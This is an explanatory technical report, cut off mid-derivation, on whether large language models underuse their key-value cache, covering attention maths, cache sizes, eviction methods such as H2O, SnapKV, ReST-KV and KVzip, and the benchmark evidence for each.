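# Do large language models underuse their KV cache, and can unused entries be identified from hidden states?

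## The KV cache and what it means for an entry to be unused

Large language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all of them are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced. To produce the next token, a transformer combines information from every token before it. The software that runs the model stores this information in the key-value cache, or KV cache, as a pair of vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token. The cache grows with every token the model reads or generates, and on long inputs it can take more memory than the model's parameters.

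Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to delete part of the cache, and in many experiments, half to three-quarters of the stored pairs can be removed with little loss in benchmark performance. In *KVzap*, Jégou and Jeblick (2026) trained a small network to pick out the dispensable pairs. They concluded from its success that "LLMs do not fully exploit the KV cache" and that the unused pairs are easy to identify from hidden states, the vectors from which a model computes its keys and values. Both claims, one about how models work and the other about prediction, depend on what "unused" means, and the word can mean at least three things.

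### How attention uses keys and values

A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at the input of a given layer is the token's hidden state there. Inside the layer, an attention head multiplies the hidden state $h$ by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query $q = hW_Q$, a key $k = hW_K$ and a value $v = hW_V$. The head then compares the query of the current token with the key of each token so far, and the result determines how much of each token's value enters the output. For $n$ stored pairs $(k_i, v_i)$ with keys of dimension $d$, the weights and the output are

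$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i v_i .$$

The first formula is the softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues point out that the dot product of two random vectors with unit-variance components has variance $d$, so without the division, a large $d$ would push the softmax into a range where training gradients almost vanish.

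For example, three stored pairs with scaled scores of 2, 1 and −3 get weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The third contributes almost nothing, but its weight is still above zero because the softmax never outputs exactly zero. Strictly speaking, every pair in the cache has some influence on every later token, so any claim that a model ignores a pair depends on a threshold.

Deleting pairs makes the remaining weights grow so that they again sum to one. If the deleted pairs had a combined weight $A$ and a weighted average value $\bar{v}$, the head's output changes by

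$$o' - o = \frac{A}{1-A}\,(o - \bar{v}).$$

This change can be small because $A$ is small, meaning that the query gave the deleted pairs little weight, or because $\bar{v}$ is close to $o$, meaning that the deleted pairs supplied much the same content as the remaining ones. Pairs that look negligible one by one can still matter together. Ten thousand pairs with a weight of 0.00005 each hold half of the total weight, so deleting all of them can change the output substantially.

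A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and another matrix combines their outputs. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, producing the hidden state at the next layer.

In the original design, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many recent models instead use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. *GQA* (Ainslie et al., 2023) converted existing models to this form by averaging the key and value matrices within each group, then continuing training for 5% of the original steps. The largest model tested, when converted to eight KV heads, had an average score of 47.1 across summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks, against 47.2 for the unconverted model. It took 0.28 seconds per sample, compared with 1.51. With a single KV head, the average score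 fell to 46.6.

When several query heads share a KV head, a key-value pair in it counts as unused only if all of them ignore it. Most eviction experiments use models with this grouping, which already store far less than an ungrouped model of the same shape would. Any saving from removing unused entries would be in addition to that.

### Why models keep the cache, and how large it gets

Language models mask attention so that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. An earlier token's hidden states, keys and values therefore do not change when the text continues, so computing the keys and values once and storing them in the KV cache gives the same result as recomputing them at every step. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* explains that without the cache, the model would process the whole text again for each new token, and the attention work for $n$ tokens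 would grow with $n^3$. With the cache, it grows with $n^2$.

Running a model thus has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the prompt in one pass and fills the cache. In decoding, it generates output token by token, and each step adds one key-value pair per KV head in every layer. Arithmetic usually limits the speed of prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decoding, which has to load the entire cache from memory for every new token but does little arithmetic on it. A smaller cache therefore speeds up decoding as well as saving memory. The same textbook calculates that a cache one-fifth the size would raise the theoretical output of LLaMA 2-13B, serving eight requests at once on eight Google TPU chips, from 659 to 1,429 tokens per second.

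Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that appears in many eviction experiments, serves as a worked example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, 32 query heads and 8 KV heads for the 8B model. Each head works with vectors of 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers. One token therefore adds

- 32 layers × 8 KV heads = 256 KV pairs,
- each with 2 × 128 = 256 numbers, or 512 bytes at 16 bits per number,
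- for a total of 131,072 bytes, about 131 KB.

*KVzip* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 16-bit cache takes about 16.3 GB at 124,000 tokens. That is about as large as the model itself, since eight billion parameters take about 16 GB at the same precision. For Qwen2.5-14B, the paper reports a cache of about 33 GB at 120,000 tokens, compared with 28 GB of parameters.

By this calculation, each token has 256 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, one key-value pair per head. A method may delete a token's pair in one head and keep its pair in another.

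### Three meanings of "unused"

A pair may be removable because it is *unread*, meaning that no later query gives it appreciable weight. For example, if one head puts its weight on the opening bracket that matches the current closing one while the model generates program code, the pair that head stores for a comma would receive almost nothing from any later token. Jégou and Jeblick use this meaning when they explain that deletion assumes some pairs "will never be attended to at all". The direct evidence would be the largest weight the pair receives from any later query, in any query head that shares it. This measurement covers only the queries that the experimenter ran. In the notation of *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), a pair stored at position $i$ may contribute at every decoding step $j > i$, and a context has unlimited possible continuations, so in practice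 "unread" always means unread by some sample of them.

A pair may instead be *redundant*, meaning that queries do draw on it but other pairs carry the same information. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Random Attention*. They inserted an invented fact, such as a variable with a four-digit value, into mathematical reasoning that a model had generated, and asked for the value 1,536 tokens later, after 15 rounds of deletion from the cache. They chose which of the eight KV heads of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, would keep the fact. When all eight kept it, the model gave the right value in 99% of trials. Accuracy fell to 83% with three heads, 60% with two, and 3% with the best single head.

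The model attends to those eight copies, but most of them are dispensable. An experimenter who deleted one copy at a time would probably find each harmless to remove, but would be badly wrong to conclude that all eight could go. Detecting redundancy requires deleting key-value pairs in groups and looking for pairs that receive real attention weight and affect the output little when deleted alone but a great deal when deleted together. The deletion formula does not fully capture this case because it describes one head, and here the duplicates sit in different heads whose outputs the model combines later.

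The third possibility is that a pair is *untested*, meaning that its information is unique and the model can use it, but nothing in the evaluation called for it. Wang and colleagues also placed a passcode once in a reasoning trace, 57 rounds of deletion before the question about it. When the policy kept the original prompt and deleted other pairs at random, the model never reproduced the passcode. With R-KV, a policy that favours pairs whose keys differ from the others in the cache, the model reproduced it in 84% of traces. Yet random deletion had looked nearly harmless on ordinary mathematics problems, where Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 91.0% with it and 92.2% with the full cache. Changing the questions while keeping the deletion the same can expose untested pairs.

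Benchmark accuracy can hold up in all three cases, so it does not show on its own which one applies. Deleting pairs that really are unread should be safe on new tasks. Deleting redundant pairs is safe only as long as enough of their duplicates survive, which becomes less likely as more of the cache is deleted. If the pairs were untested, the result holds for the workload in the experiment and possibly for no other.

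### Eviction and sparse attention

Eviction permanently deletes a key-value pair, whereas sparse attention skips it for one query but keeps it in memory for later ones. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites SeerAttention-R as an example of sparse attention, in which a trained gate predicts which blocks of the cache matter at the current step and activates only those. This reduces computation per token, but memory use still grows in proportion to the length of the text. Eviction can hold memory to a fixed limit, but a later query may need a pair that has been deleted. *Dual-QK* (2026) argues for sparse attention on the grounds that a token's importance changes from one query to the next, and a skipped pair remains available to later queries.

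The success of sparse attention is weak evidence that models leave entries unused. If each query needs only 1% of the entries, a hundred queries that share no entries still need the whole cache. Eviction experiments are a stronger test, because a deleted entry is unavailable to every later query.

The timing of the deletion also matters. Jégou and Jeblick delete pairs only after the attention step in each layer, so every prompt token can use the complete cache during prefill. By the time a pair is deleted, its content may already have passed into the hidden states of later prompt tokens, whose own keys and values remain. If so, the pair was unnecessary for decoding, but the model still needed it during prefill. Dynamic Memory Sparsification, a trained method that Jégou and Jeblick discuss as the closest to their own, deletes pairs before the attention step, so prompt tokens have to do without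 them from the start.

### The benchmarks and the unit of comparison

Five benchmarks supply much of the evidence.

- **RULER.** Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) built this synthetic benchmark of 13 tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, including needle-in-a-haystack tasks, which hide a short fact such as a "magic number" in long filler text and then ask for it.
- **LongBench.** Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) assembled 21 datasets in English and Chinese, with 4,750 test items that cover question answering, summarisation, learning from examples, synthetic tasks and code completion.
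- **SCBench.** *SCBench* (2024) consists of 12 tasks in which several requests or conversation turns reuse one cached context.
- **AIME.** The American Invitational Mathematics Examination has 30 olympiad-level problems a year, each with an integer answer.
- **MATH500.** This is a set of 500 mathematics problems, easier on average than AIME's.

These benchmarks differ in how much they can reveal about untested pairs. A needle task depends on a few tokens among thousands, so a method can delete most of the filler without lowering its score. Other RULER tasks, such as finding the most common words in a long list, spread the relevant information over much more of the input. SCBench tests eviction most directly, since a cache that suits the first question may fail the second. As expected, methods that hold less than the full cache did well there in single-turn settings but struggled in more complex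 interactions. On AIME and MATH500, the prompt is short and the model's own reasoning fills the cache, so they test whether a model can do without parts of that reasoning. AIME scores are also coarse, as one problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Papers report the amount of deletion in several ways, so this report uses the *fraction removed*, the share of all KV pairs that a method evicts. A compression ratio of $r$ corresponds to a fraction of $1 - 1/r$, so ratios of 2, 3 and 4 mean fractions of 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. A "cache budget" of 30% means a fraction of 0.7, which would reduce the 16.3 GB cache of Llama-3.1-8B to about 4.9 GB. Some methods keep a fixed number of pairs per head, so the fraction rises with the length of the text. Wang and colleagues allow 1,024 pairs per head on MATH500, which removes roughly 0.75 of a 4,096-token trace and 0.875 of an 8,192-token trace. The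 fraction is an average over heads and layers. Kim and colleagues rank pairs across all heads at once, so at a fraction of 0.7 one head may lose nearly all its entries while another keeps most of them.

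## Evidence from attention weights

The oldest argument that models leave much of the KV cache unused is based on attention weights. At each step, a head typically puts most of its weight on a few earlier tokens. If those same tokens kept receiving most of the weight at later steps, the model could delete the others from the cache. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 used this idea to choose which entries to delete, predicting the weights from future queries based on those from past queries.

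### Three early selection rules

H2O (Heavy-Hitter Oracle, 2023) adds up the attention that each entry has received so far and evicts the entries with the lowest totals. *Scissorhands* (Liu, Liao and colleagues, 2023) states and tests the assumption behind such rules. Its "persistence of importance" hypothesis is that a token will strongly influence a later step only if it has already strongly influenced an earlier one.

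They first looked at the attention weights of OPT-6B, an open model from Meta, on a single sentence of web text. They counted a weight as high if it exceeded $1/t$, the weight each of $t$ tokens would get if the head spread its attention evenly. At positions 178, 228 and 278, high weights fell on the same earlier tokens, including positions 27, 63, 98, 121, 152 and 177.

In a broader test, they cut texts in half and looked at the first-half tokens that received a high weight from at least one position in the second half. In most layers, more than 95% of these tokens had already received a high weight from some position in the first half, though the share dipped in the later layers. This overlap was not automatic, because well under 100% of first-half tokens received a high weight from within that half.

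This result supports a weaker claim than an eviction rule needs. A token counts as important early on if it receives an above-average weight from just one position. The test therefore shows that later steps draw on a known pool of tokens, but not that past weights rank the tokens in that pool correctly, and a rule that keeps only 5% of the entries depends on that ranking. The second half of each text also continued the first, so a question about a detail that the text never returned to would be a harder test.

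Scissorhands counts how often each entry's attention weight fell below $1/t$ over a window of recent steps. When the cache is full, it evicts the entries with the highest counts but always keeps the most recent tokens. Liu and colleagues reported that it could remove up to 80% of the cache with no loss of quality.

SnapKV (2024) averages the attention weights that each entry receives from only the last part of the prompt, where the user's question usually appears, and evicts entries once, at the end of prefill.

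Later comparisons favour SnapKV over H2O, but by different margins. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, tested both rules on 16 LongBench tasks with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, removing 90% or 95% of the cache. SnapKV averaged 1.8 points below the full cache and H2O 26.6 points below. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, found a much smaller gap between the two rules. With Mistral-7B and 512 tokens kept per head, H2O averaged 37.2 on LongBench, SnapKV 40.3 and the full cache 42.5.

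Part of H2O's deficit arises because it sums attention over queries. More queries can attend to early tokens than to late ones, so early tokens collect larger totals whatever they contain. When Zhang and colleagues corrected for this, H2O's deficit shrank to 9.5 points, but on needle tasks the correction could favour tokens merely because they were recent. They attribute much of the remaining deficit to H2O's use of queries from the entire prompt, including its formatting, because these may be very different from the queries that generate the answer.

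They also exchanged only the entries close to the cutoff between keeping and evicting. This closed most of the gap between H2O and SnapKV, while random exchanges of the same size did not. The two rules therefore differ in a fairly small number of borderline decisions.

### How much one deletion changes the output

All three rules treat a low weight as a sign of low importance. The deletion formula from the previous section shows when that holds, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a head gives an entry the weight $a$, and the entry's value is $v$. Let $r$ be the weighted average of all the other values, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. The head's output is then

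$$o = a\,v + (1-a)\,r .$$

Deletion leaves only the other values, so the new output $o'$ is simply $r$. Solving the first equation for $r$ gives

$$o' = \frac{o - a\,v}{1-a}, \qquad o' - o = \frac{a\,(o - v)}{1-a}.$$

The same reasoning works for a group. Let $E$ be the evicted entries and $S$ the retained ones, let $\rho$ be the total weight on $E$, and let $o_E$ and $o_S$ be the outputs that the head would compute over each set alone. Then $o = \rho\,o_E + (1-\rho)\,o_S$, and the output after eviction is $o_S$, so the error is

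$$o - o' = \rho\,(o_E - o_S).$$

Attention weights supply only $\rho$, and not the difference between the two outputs.

Deleting a cache entry can change the output substantially even when the entry's value is close to zero. Suppose such an entry has an attention weight of 0.6. If the output after deletion is $r$, the output before deletion was about $0.4\,r$, so the deletion multiplies the output by about 2.5. The entry added almost no content, but it reduced the weights on the other entries. A score that multiplied the attention weight by the length of the value vector would be close to zero here and would wrongly mark the entry as safe to delete.

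In the second case, the weight is small and the value is unusual. Suppose $r$ has length 1, and the entry has a weight of 0.02 and a value ten times as long as $r$, at right angles to it. Deleting the entry changes the output by about 0.20, a fifth of the output's length. Suppose another entry in the same head has a weight of 0.2 and a value equal to $r$. Deleting that entry changes the output by only 0.05, but a rule that ranks entries by weight would delete the first entry before it.

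### Attention sinks

In many attention heads, a large share of the weight falls on a token with little meaning of its own, usually the special marker that opens every text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trace the name "attention sink" to Xiao and colleagues, who found that a model restricted to a window of recent tokens keeps its performance only if the cache also retains the sink tokens. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B falls on the opening marker in a typical prompt.

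One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model, attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, which acts as an attention sink and has the shortest value vector of those plotted. Because that vector is near zero, attending to it lets the head leave the current token's hidden state almost unchanged.

Barbero and colleagues argue that models need heads that mostly do nothing, because attention mixes information between tokens. Over many layers and long texts, repeated mixing would make tokens' hidden states more and more alike, until the model could no longer tell them apart. These heads slow this down. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to the hidden states of other tokens. It spread much further when they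 removed the opening marker.

Gemma learned to rely on the marker during training, so removing it may disrupt the model in other ways. But if the argument is right, sinks should also be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues confirmed the first prediction in the Llama 3.1 family and the second in models they trained themselves.

Attention sinks distort any count of unused entries. Suppose a sink takes 0.8 of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens. The other 999 entries share 0.2, or about 0.0002 each on average, while the threshold of $1/t$ is 0.001. An ordinary entry must therefore receive five times the average for ordinary entries to count as important, even though these entries supply nearly all the content. The head looks very sparse partly because it retrieves very little content.

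Keeping the sinks is necessary but far from sufficient. StreamingLLM, which Xiao and colleagues based on their finding, keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. An, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ReST-KV* on RULER, using Llama-3.1-8B and a budget of 1,024 tokens per layer. Averaged across lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, it scored 16.5, compared with 67.1 for SnapKV with the same budget and 93.5 for the full cache.

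### Attention while reading and attention while answering

The deletion formula applies to one query at a time, but an eviction rule has to act before later queries exist. H2O and SnapKV use queries from the prompt instead. Kim and colleagues tested how well these substitute for later queries, using Llama-3.1-8B and a 163-token passage from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. For each KV pair, they recorded the highest attention weight it received while the model read the passage and the highest it received during later tasks, including two questions and a summary.

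During prefill, attention was dense, with high weights on many entries. In the later tasks it was much sparser, and the entries those tasks used did not overlap with the prefill pattern. In Kim and colleagues' explanation, the model exchanges information between tokens during prefill to build a representation of the passage. Afterwards, it can look up the finished representations, and it also draws on knowledge in its parameters.

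The two questions also drew on largely different entries. One asked to whom the Virgin Mary reputedly appeared at Lourdes, and the other asked what stands in front of the school's main building. Entries with a high weight for one question tended to have a low weight for the other. A measurement based on the first question alone would have labelled many of the entries needed for the second as unread.

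These heatmaps come from one short passage in one model, and Kim and colleagues give no numerical measure of their overlap. The heatmaps seem to contradict the 95% figure from Scissorhands, which may be because the two studies measured different things. In Scissorhands, Liu and colleagues tested whether the tokens that matter later had ever received an above-average weight before. When prefill attention is dense, a great many tokens meet that condition, and the tokens with the highest prefill weights can still be the wrong ones to keep. The studies also differ in their models and in their later queries, which in Scissorhands came from the same running text.

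Accuracy tests fit the heatmaps. On SQuAD, SnapKV did well when Kim and colleagues repeated prefill and eviction for every question, but its accuracy fell sharply when they reused the cache selected for the first question. When entries were evicted before any question was known, both H2O and SnapKV lost accuracy on several benchmarks with only a tenth of the entries removed.

Bilal and colleagues tried to obtain better queries. Before evicting entries, their method, LORE-KV, has the model write a few short draft continuations of the prompt, by default four drafts of eight tokens each. It scores the cache with the queries from these drafts and from the end of the prompt, then discards the drafts. They tested it on LongBench with Mistral-7B, keeping 128 tokens per head. LongBench's English inputs average about 1,200 to 18,400 words, depending on the task, so this budget removes roughly 90%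 or more of the entries. The average score was 35.9 with queries from the end of the prompt alone, 39.8 with one draft and 40.3 with four, against 42.5 for the full cache.

A single draft produced about nine-tenths of the gain, which suggests that the choice of queries had been the main weakness. It is less clear why drafting helps. Bilal and colleagues also measured how closely the scoring queries resembled those the model later used when answering, and this similarity barely changed, from 0.785 for the end of the prompt to 0.786 with one draft. Either small differences in the queries matter a great deal or the similarity measure misses what makes the drafts useful.

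### Scoring entries by their effect on the output

If importance depends on values as well as weights, a score that includes both should be better at choosing which entries to keep. Several methods from 2026 use the deletion formula directly. ReST-KV (An et al.) scores each entry by the length of the change $a(o-v)/(1-a)$, after applying the matrix that combines the heads' outputs. It also smooths the scores over recent queries and neighbouring positions.

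On LongBench with Llama-3.1-8B and 128 tokens per layer, ranking by attention weight alone scored 32.98, the complete method 35.86 and the full cache 39.96. Removing the output-based score lowered the method's result to 33.95, a loss of 1.9 points. Removing either kind of smoothing had a similar effect, with losses of 1.8 and 2.4 points. The three losses add up to more than twice the method's 2.9-point gain over attention weight alone, so the components depend on one another, and no fixed part of the gain can be attributed to the output-based score.

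Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect more cleanly. They left everything in SnapKV unchanged except the ranking score, which they replaced with a version of the deletion formula for blocks of adjacent tokens. They compared the two scores in 96 cells, each a combination of one task, one model and one budget. The results were:

| Cells | Number | Share where the value-aware score did better | Average change (points) |
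|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV trailed the full cache | 62 | 72.6% | +0.54 |
| SnapKV matched or beat the full cache | 34 | 32.4% | −0.44 |
| All | 96 | 58.3% | +0.20 |

The overall gain of 0.20 points is small next to SnapKV's average deficit of 1.8. The split between the two groups also overstates the effect, because SnapKV's score determines both a cell's group and the size of its change. A cell where SnapKV scored low by chance would therefore tend to improve under any new score. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by sorting the cells using half of the examples and measuring the change on the other half. The average changes shrank to +0.32 and −0.20, and the interval for the second included zero.

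The value-aware score did not help with inputs whose evidence is spread over interdependent parts, as in code or structured records. Of the seven such cells where SnapKV trailed the full cache, the score improved only three, and the average fell by 0.59 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ranking pieces separately breaks up evidence that is useful only as a whole, but seven cells are too few to be conclusive.

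LORE-KV also uses the deletion formula, but Bilal and colleagues conclude from their ablations that the formula adds only minor refinements compared with the choice of queries. But in the same paper, AnDPro, an earlier method that takes values into account but uses no drafts, scored 39.0 with Mistral-7B at 128 tokens per head, 3.1 points above LORE-KV's own scoring with queries from the end of the prompt. How a method uses the values may therefore matter as much as whether it uses them.

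These differences are clearest when almost the whole cache is removed. On LongBench with Llama-3.1-8B, at 128 tokens per head, SnapKV scored 43.2, LORE-KV 46.1 and the full cache 49.3. At 1,024 tokens per head, SnapKV scored 48.3 and LORE-KV 48.7. With a larger cache, even a crude ranking keeps most of the entries needed to answer a single question.

### What attention weights can establish

For one head and one query, a low total weight on a set of entries is sound evidence that the head does not use them. In the error $\rho\,(o_E - o_S)$, both outputs are weighted averages of stored values, so they cannot be farther apart than the head's two most distant values. If the evicted entries hold 1% of the weight ($\rho = 0.01$), the output moves by at most 1% of that distance. Later experiments measured $\rho$ directly.

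Extending this bound to a different question assumes that the new queries resemble the old ones, and the two SQuAD questions show how easily that assumption fails. Kim and colleagues address this by scoring entries while the model repeats its entire context, so that the queries cover all of it.

Attention weights cannot show which entries are redundant, because a redundant entry may receive a high weight. Suppose two entries have the same value $v$ and a weight of 0.45 each, and a third has a weight of 0.1 and a value of zero. The output is $0.9\,v$. Deleting one of the duplicates and renormalizing the remaining weights changes the output only to about $0.82\,v$, even though the deleted entry had nearly half the weight, while deleting both changes it to zero.

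The deletion formula gives two duplicates the same low score because either one is dispensable, so methods that use it may evict both. ReST-KV and LORE-KV score entries one at a time, while Zhang and colleagues' version scores one block at a time. Duplicates in different heads, such as the eight copies of the invented fact in the previous section, are even harder to detect. Bilal and colleagues list such interactions between heads and layers among the things LORE-KV leaves out.

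## Scoring entries by making the model repeat its context

Attention-based scoring needs queries, but the queries from future questions do not exist yet at the time of eviction. KVzip instead gives the model its whole context a second time, with an instruction to repeat it. Each token of the repeated context produces a query that can attend to the complete cache. Kim and colleagues keep the entries that these queries attend to and evict the rest. They assume that an entry the model barely uses to repeat the text will rarely matter for anything else.

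### The scoring pass

The procedure has four steps.

1. The model reads the context once, which fills the cache.
2. The model then receives the instruction "Repeat the previous context:" followed by a second copy of the context. It does not write this copy itself. Because it gets the correct text as input (a technique called teacher forcing), one forward pass can process many positions in parallel.
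3. For each KV pair, KVzip records the highest attention weight that any position in this second input gives it, in any of the query heads that share the KV head.
4. KVzip ranks the entries of all layers and heads together and evicts the lowest until it reaches the chosen fraction.

For KV head $h$ in layer $l$, shared by $G$ query heads, the score of the entry for token $i$ is

$$S_{l,h}(i) = \max_{g=1,\dots,G}\ \max_{j}\ A^{(g)}_{l,h}(j,i),$$

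where $A^{(g)}_{l,h}(j,i)$ is the weight that position $j$ of the second input gives to entry $i$ in query head $g$. The maximum suits copying, because the model may need an entry only at the moment it reaches the matching place in the text. An average over thousands of positions would make such an entry look useless.

The softmax that produces these weights also includes the keys of the second copy, up to the current position. The repeated text therefore takes attention weight away from the original entries, and a head that attends mainly to its most recent tokens will give low scores to the whole original context.

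### A worked example

Suppose a context has four tokens and the model has two KV heads, A and B, with the following scores.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.02 | **0.61** | **0.05** | **0.33** |
| Head B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | **0.04** |

Removing half of the eight entries leaves the four in bold. Head A keeps tokens 2, 3 and 4, and head B keeps only token 4, so token 1 is removed from both heads. A rule that gave each head the same budget would have kept tokens 2 and 4 in both heads, replacing head A's entry for token 3, which scored 0.05, with head B's entry for token 2, which scored 0.03.

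Head A's scores add up to 1.01, although a single query's attention weights total at most 1, because each score is a maximum and different positions in the copy may have produced them. The sum of several entries' scores is still an upper limit on their combined weight for any one query. For any token the model repeats, the three entries deleted from head B therefore receive at most 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.06 of the weight. By the error formula in the previous section, deleting them changes the head's output by at most 6% of the distance between its two most distant values.

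This limit soon becomes useless in a realistic cache. If 1,400 deleted entries each have a score of 0.001, the limit is 1.4, which rules out nothing. The scores do not show whether those entries received their weight from 1,400 different queries, which would be harmless, or all from the same one. This may partly explain why Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, found the root mean square of an entry's attention weights to be a more robust score than the maximum. Their method keeps a subset of the original keys and recalculates the values so that the smaller cache reproduces the full one's attention outputs on a set of sample queries. It also adds a correction to each remaining key to make up for the missing weight.

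Zweiger and colleagues also tested whether heads need different budgets. In Qwen3-4B, they cut every KV head to 5% of its entries and then varied the budget of one head at a time. Some heads barely benefited from more entries, while others benefited a lot. The ranking of the heads stayed much the same across texts, and removing unequal budgets hurt their results more than removing any other component they tested. Kim and colleagues likewise found on SQuAD that ranking the entries of all heads together works better than giving each head an equal budget.

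Part of the repetition score thus depends on the head rather than the text, so Kim and colleagues also made a version of KVzip that scores whole heads. They ranked the heads by each one's highest entry score on a single 88,000-token book, then used that ranking for every later text. Across 12 benchmarks, this did better on average than DuoAttention, which needs several hours of optimisation on eight GPUs to choose its heads. KVzip's scoring took less than a minute.

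### Chunks and cost

Repeating a long context in one piece would need too much memory. For 124,000 tokens, the attention matrix for one query head would have 124,000 × 248,000 weights and take up more than 60 GB at 16 bits per weight. Fast attention software normally avoids storing this matrix by computing the output in blocks. KVzip cannot use this shortcut directly, because it has to normalise over the keys first and then take a maximum over the queries.

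Kim and colleagues therefore divide the context into chunks of 2,000 tokens and have the model repeat one chunk at a time. From the second chunk on, the instruction includes the last eight tokens of the previous chunk to mark where the model should start. If we ignore the short instruction, the matrix for each query head shrinks to 2,000 × 4,000 weights, or 16 MB.

The model can access the entire cache while it repeats a chunk, but KVzip calculates the scoring weights separately, over only that chunk and its copy. An entry's score therefore depends only on queries that repeat its own chunk. If the model uses a definition on page 1 to make sense of page 50, that use doesn't raise the definition's score. With 70% of entries removed, changing the chunk size altered performance on SCBench by less than 2% on average. Either little of the attention during repetition crosses chunk boundaries, or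 the attention that does cross them hardly matters for those tasks.

In an ordinary prefill of $n$ tokens, each token attends only to the keys of the tokens before it, $n/2$ on average, for a total of $n^2/2$ comparisons. During repetition, each token attends to all $n$ cached keys and the earlier part of its own chunk of $m$ tokens, for a total of $n^2 + nm/2$. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, scoring therefore takes about twice as much attention computation as the prefill, in addition to the prefill itself. Lin, Geng and Bourgeat (2026) confirmed this with timings in *EchoPress*. For Qwen3-8B and a context of 128,000 tokens, prefill took 35 seconds on one A100 GPU, and KVzip added another 77.

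The extra computation is acceptable when many questions share one document, because the model has to repeat the document only once. It is much harder to justify for a single question. Jégou and Jeblick add that KVzip cannot run during decoding, so it cannot compress the cache entries that a model adds as it generates a long reasoning trace.

### Why repetition might stand in for any question

Repetition tests whether a reduced cache has kept the information in the context. If the model can reproduce the context word for word from the reduced cache, it could read its own reproduction, rebuild the full cache and answer any question as well as before.

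However, KVzip does not meet the conditions of this argument. It measures attention while the full cache is present, so it never checks whether the reduced cache is enough to reproduce the text. It also skips the rebuilding step, and the model answers questions directly from the reduced cache. Even if the information survives, it may be in a form the model can copy from but not reason with. Whether the scores carry over to other tasks therefore has to be tested.

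Kim and colleagues tested it by extending the heatmap comparison from the previous section. They plotted each KV entry's highest attention weight during repetition against its highest weight during each of three other tasks. Two of these, question answering and summarising, used the same SQuAD passage, and the third, reasoning, used a short word problem. In all three plots, the entries that the other task used heavily also had high scores in repetition, but the other task made little use of many entries with high repetition scores. The entries needed for each task were thus roughly a subset of those needed for repetition. The entries used for two different questions about the SQuAD passage showed no such relation.

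The overlap between the entries used in repetition and those used in other tasks is informative because attention was sparser during repetition than during prefill. If repetition gave high scores to everything, it would cover every other task trivially. The evidence is still thin because it comes from one passage, one word problem and one model.

Their second test varied how much of the context the model repeated. On SQuAD, they compared the complete procedure with three reduced versions: the instruction followed by only the first 10% of the context, the instruction followed by only the last 10%, and the instruction alone. Only full repetition prevented a loss of accuracy. This would be expected if the model reads an entry mainly while repeating the surrounding text, because the reduced versions never produce the right queries for most of the context. The test shows that the queries have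 to cover the whole context, but not that repetition covers it better than other methods would.

Zweiger and colleagues provide that comparison for their own method. They drew sample queries from four sources:

- the ordinary prefill;
- a repetition of the context, as in KVzip;
- "self-study", in which the model responds to prompts such as "Aggregate all key facts mentioned in the context";
- random vectors.

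Self-study gave the best results, followed closely by repetition and then ordinary prefill. Even random vectors worked to some extent. With Gemma-3-12B and a 60,000-token context, generating the queries took 139 seconds for self-study, 8 for repetition and 7 for prefill.

Repetition is a good substitute for more realistic queries and takes much less computation. But it is surprising that the prefill queries come so close, because attention during prefill looked so unlike attention during later tasks in Kim and colleagues' heatmaps. One likely reason is that Zweiger and colleagues compare each sample query with every key in the context, including the later keys that masking hides during a real prefill.

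### How much of the score prefill already contains

Lin and colleagues developed EchoPress, which approximates KVzip's scores without repeating most of the context, using the queries and keys computed during prefill. They identify three ways in which repetition differs from prefill.

When the model repeats a token, it can attend to every key in the original chunk, including those of later tokens, which are masked during prefill. This matters for copying because the model has to use the key of the next token to find it.

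Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The match between a query and a key therefore depends on how far apart they are. A repeated token comes after the whole context, so its query has a different rotation than in prefill.

When the model repeats its context, each query comes from a hidden state that reflects the entire context, whereas a query during prefill reflects only the text up to its own token.

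EchoPress corrects for the first two differences with simple arithmetic. For a context of $n$ tokens, a repeat instruction of $P$ tokens and a chunk that starts at position $a$, every token in the chunk moves by $\Delta = n + P - a$ positions. With 10,000 tokens of context and an instruction of 10 tokens, the token at position 2,500 in the chunk that starts at 2,000 moves by 8,010 positions to 10,510. EchoPress applies the rotation $R_\Delta$ to the stored query and compares the result with all the keys in the chunk.

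It also imitates the second copy, which draws some of the attention away from the original. This takes no new comparisons, because rotating a query and a key by the same angle leaves their match unchanged:

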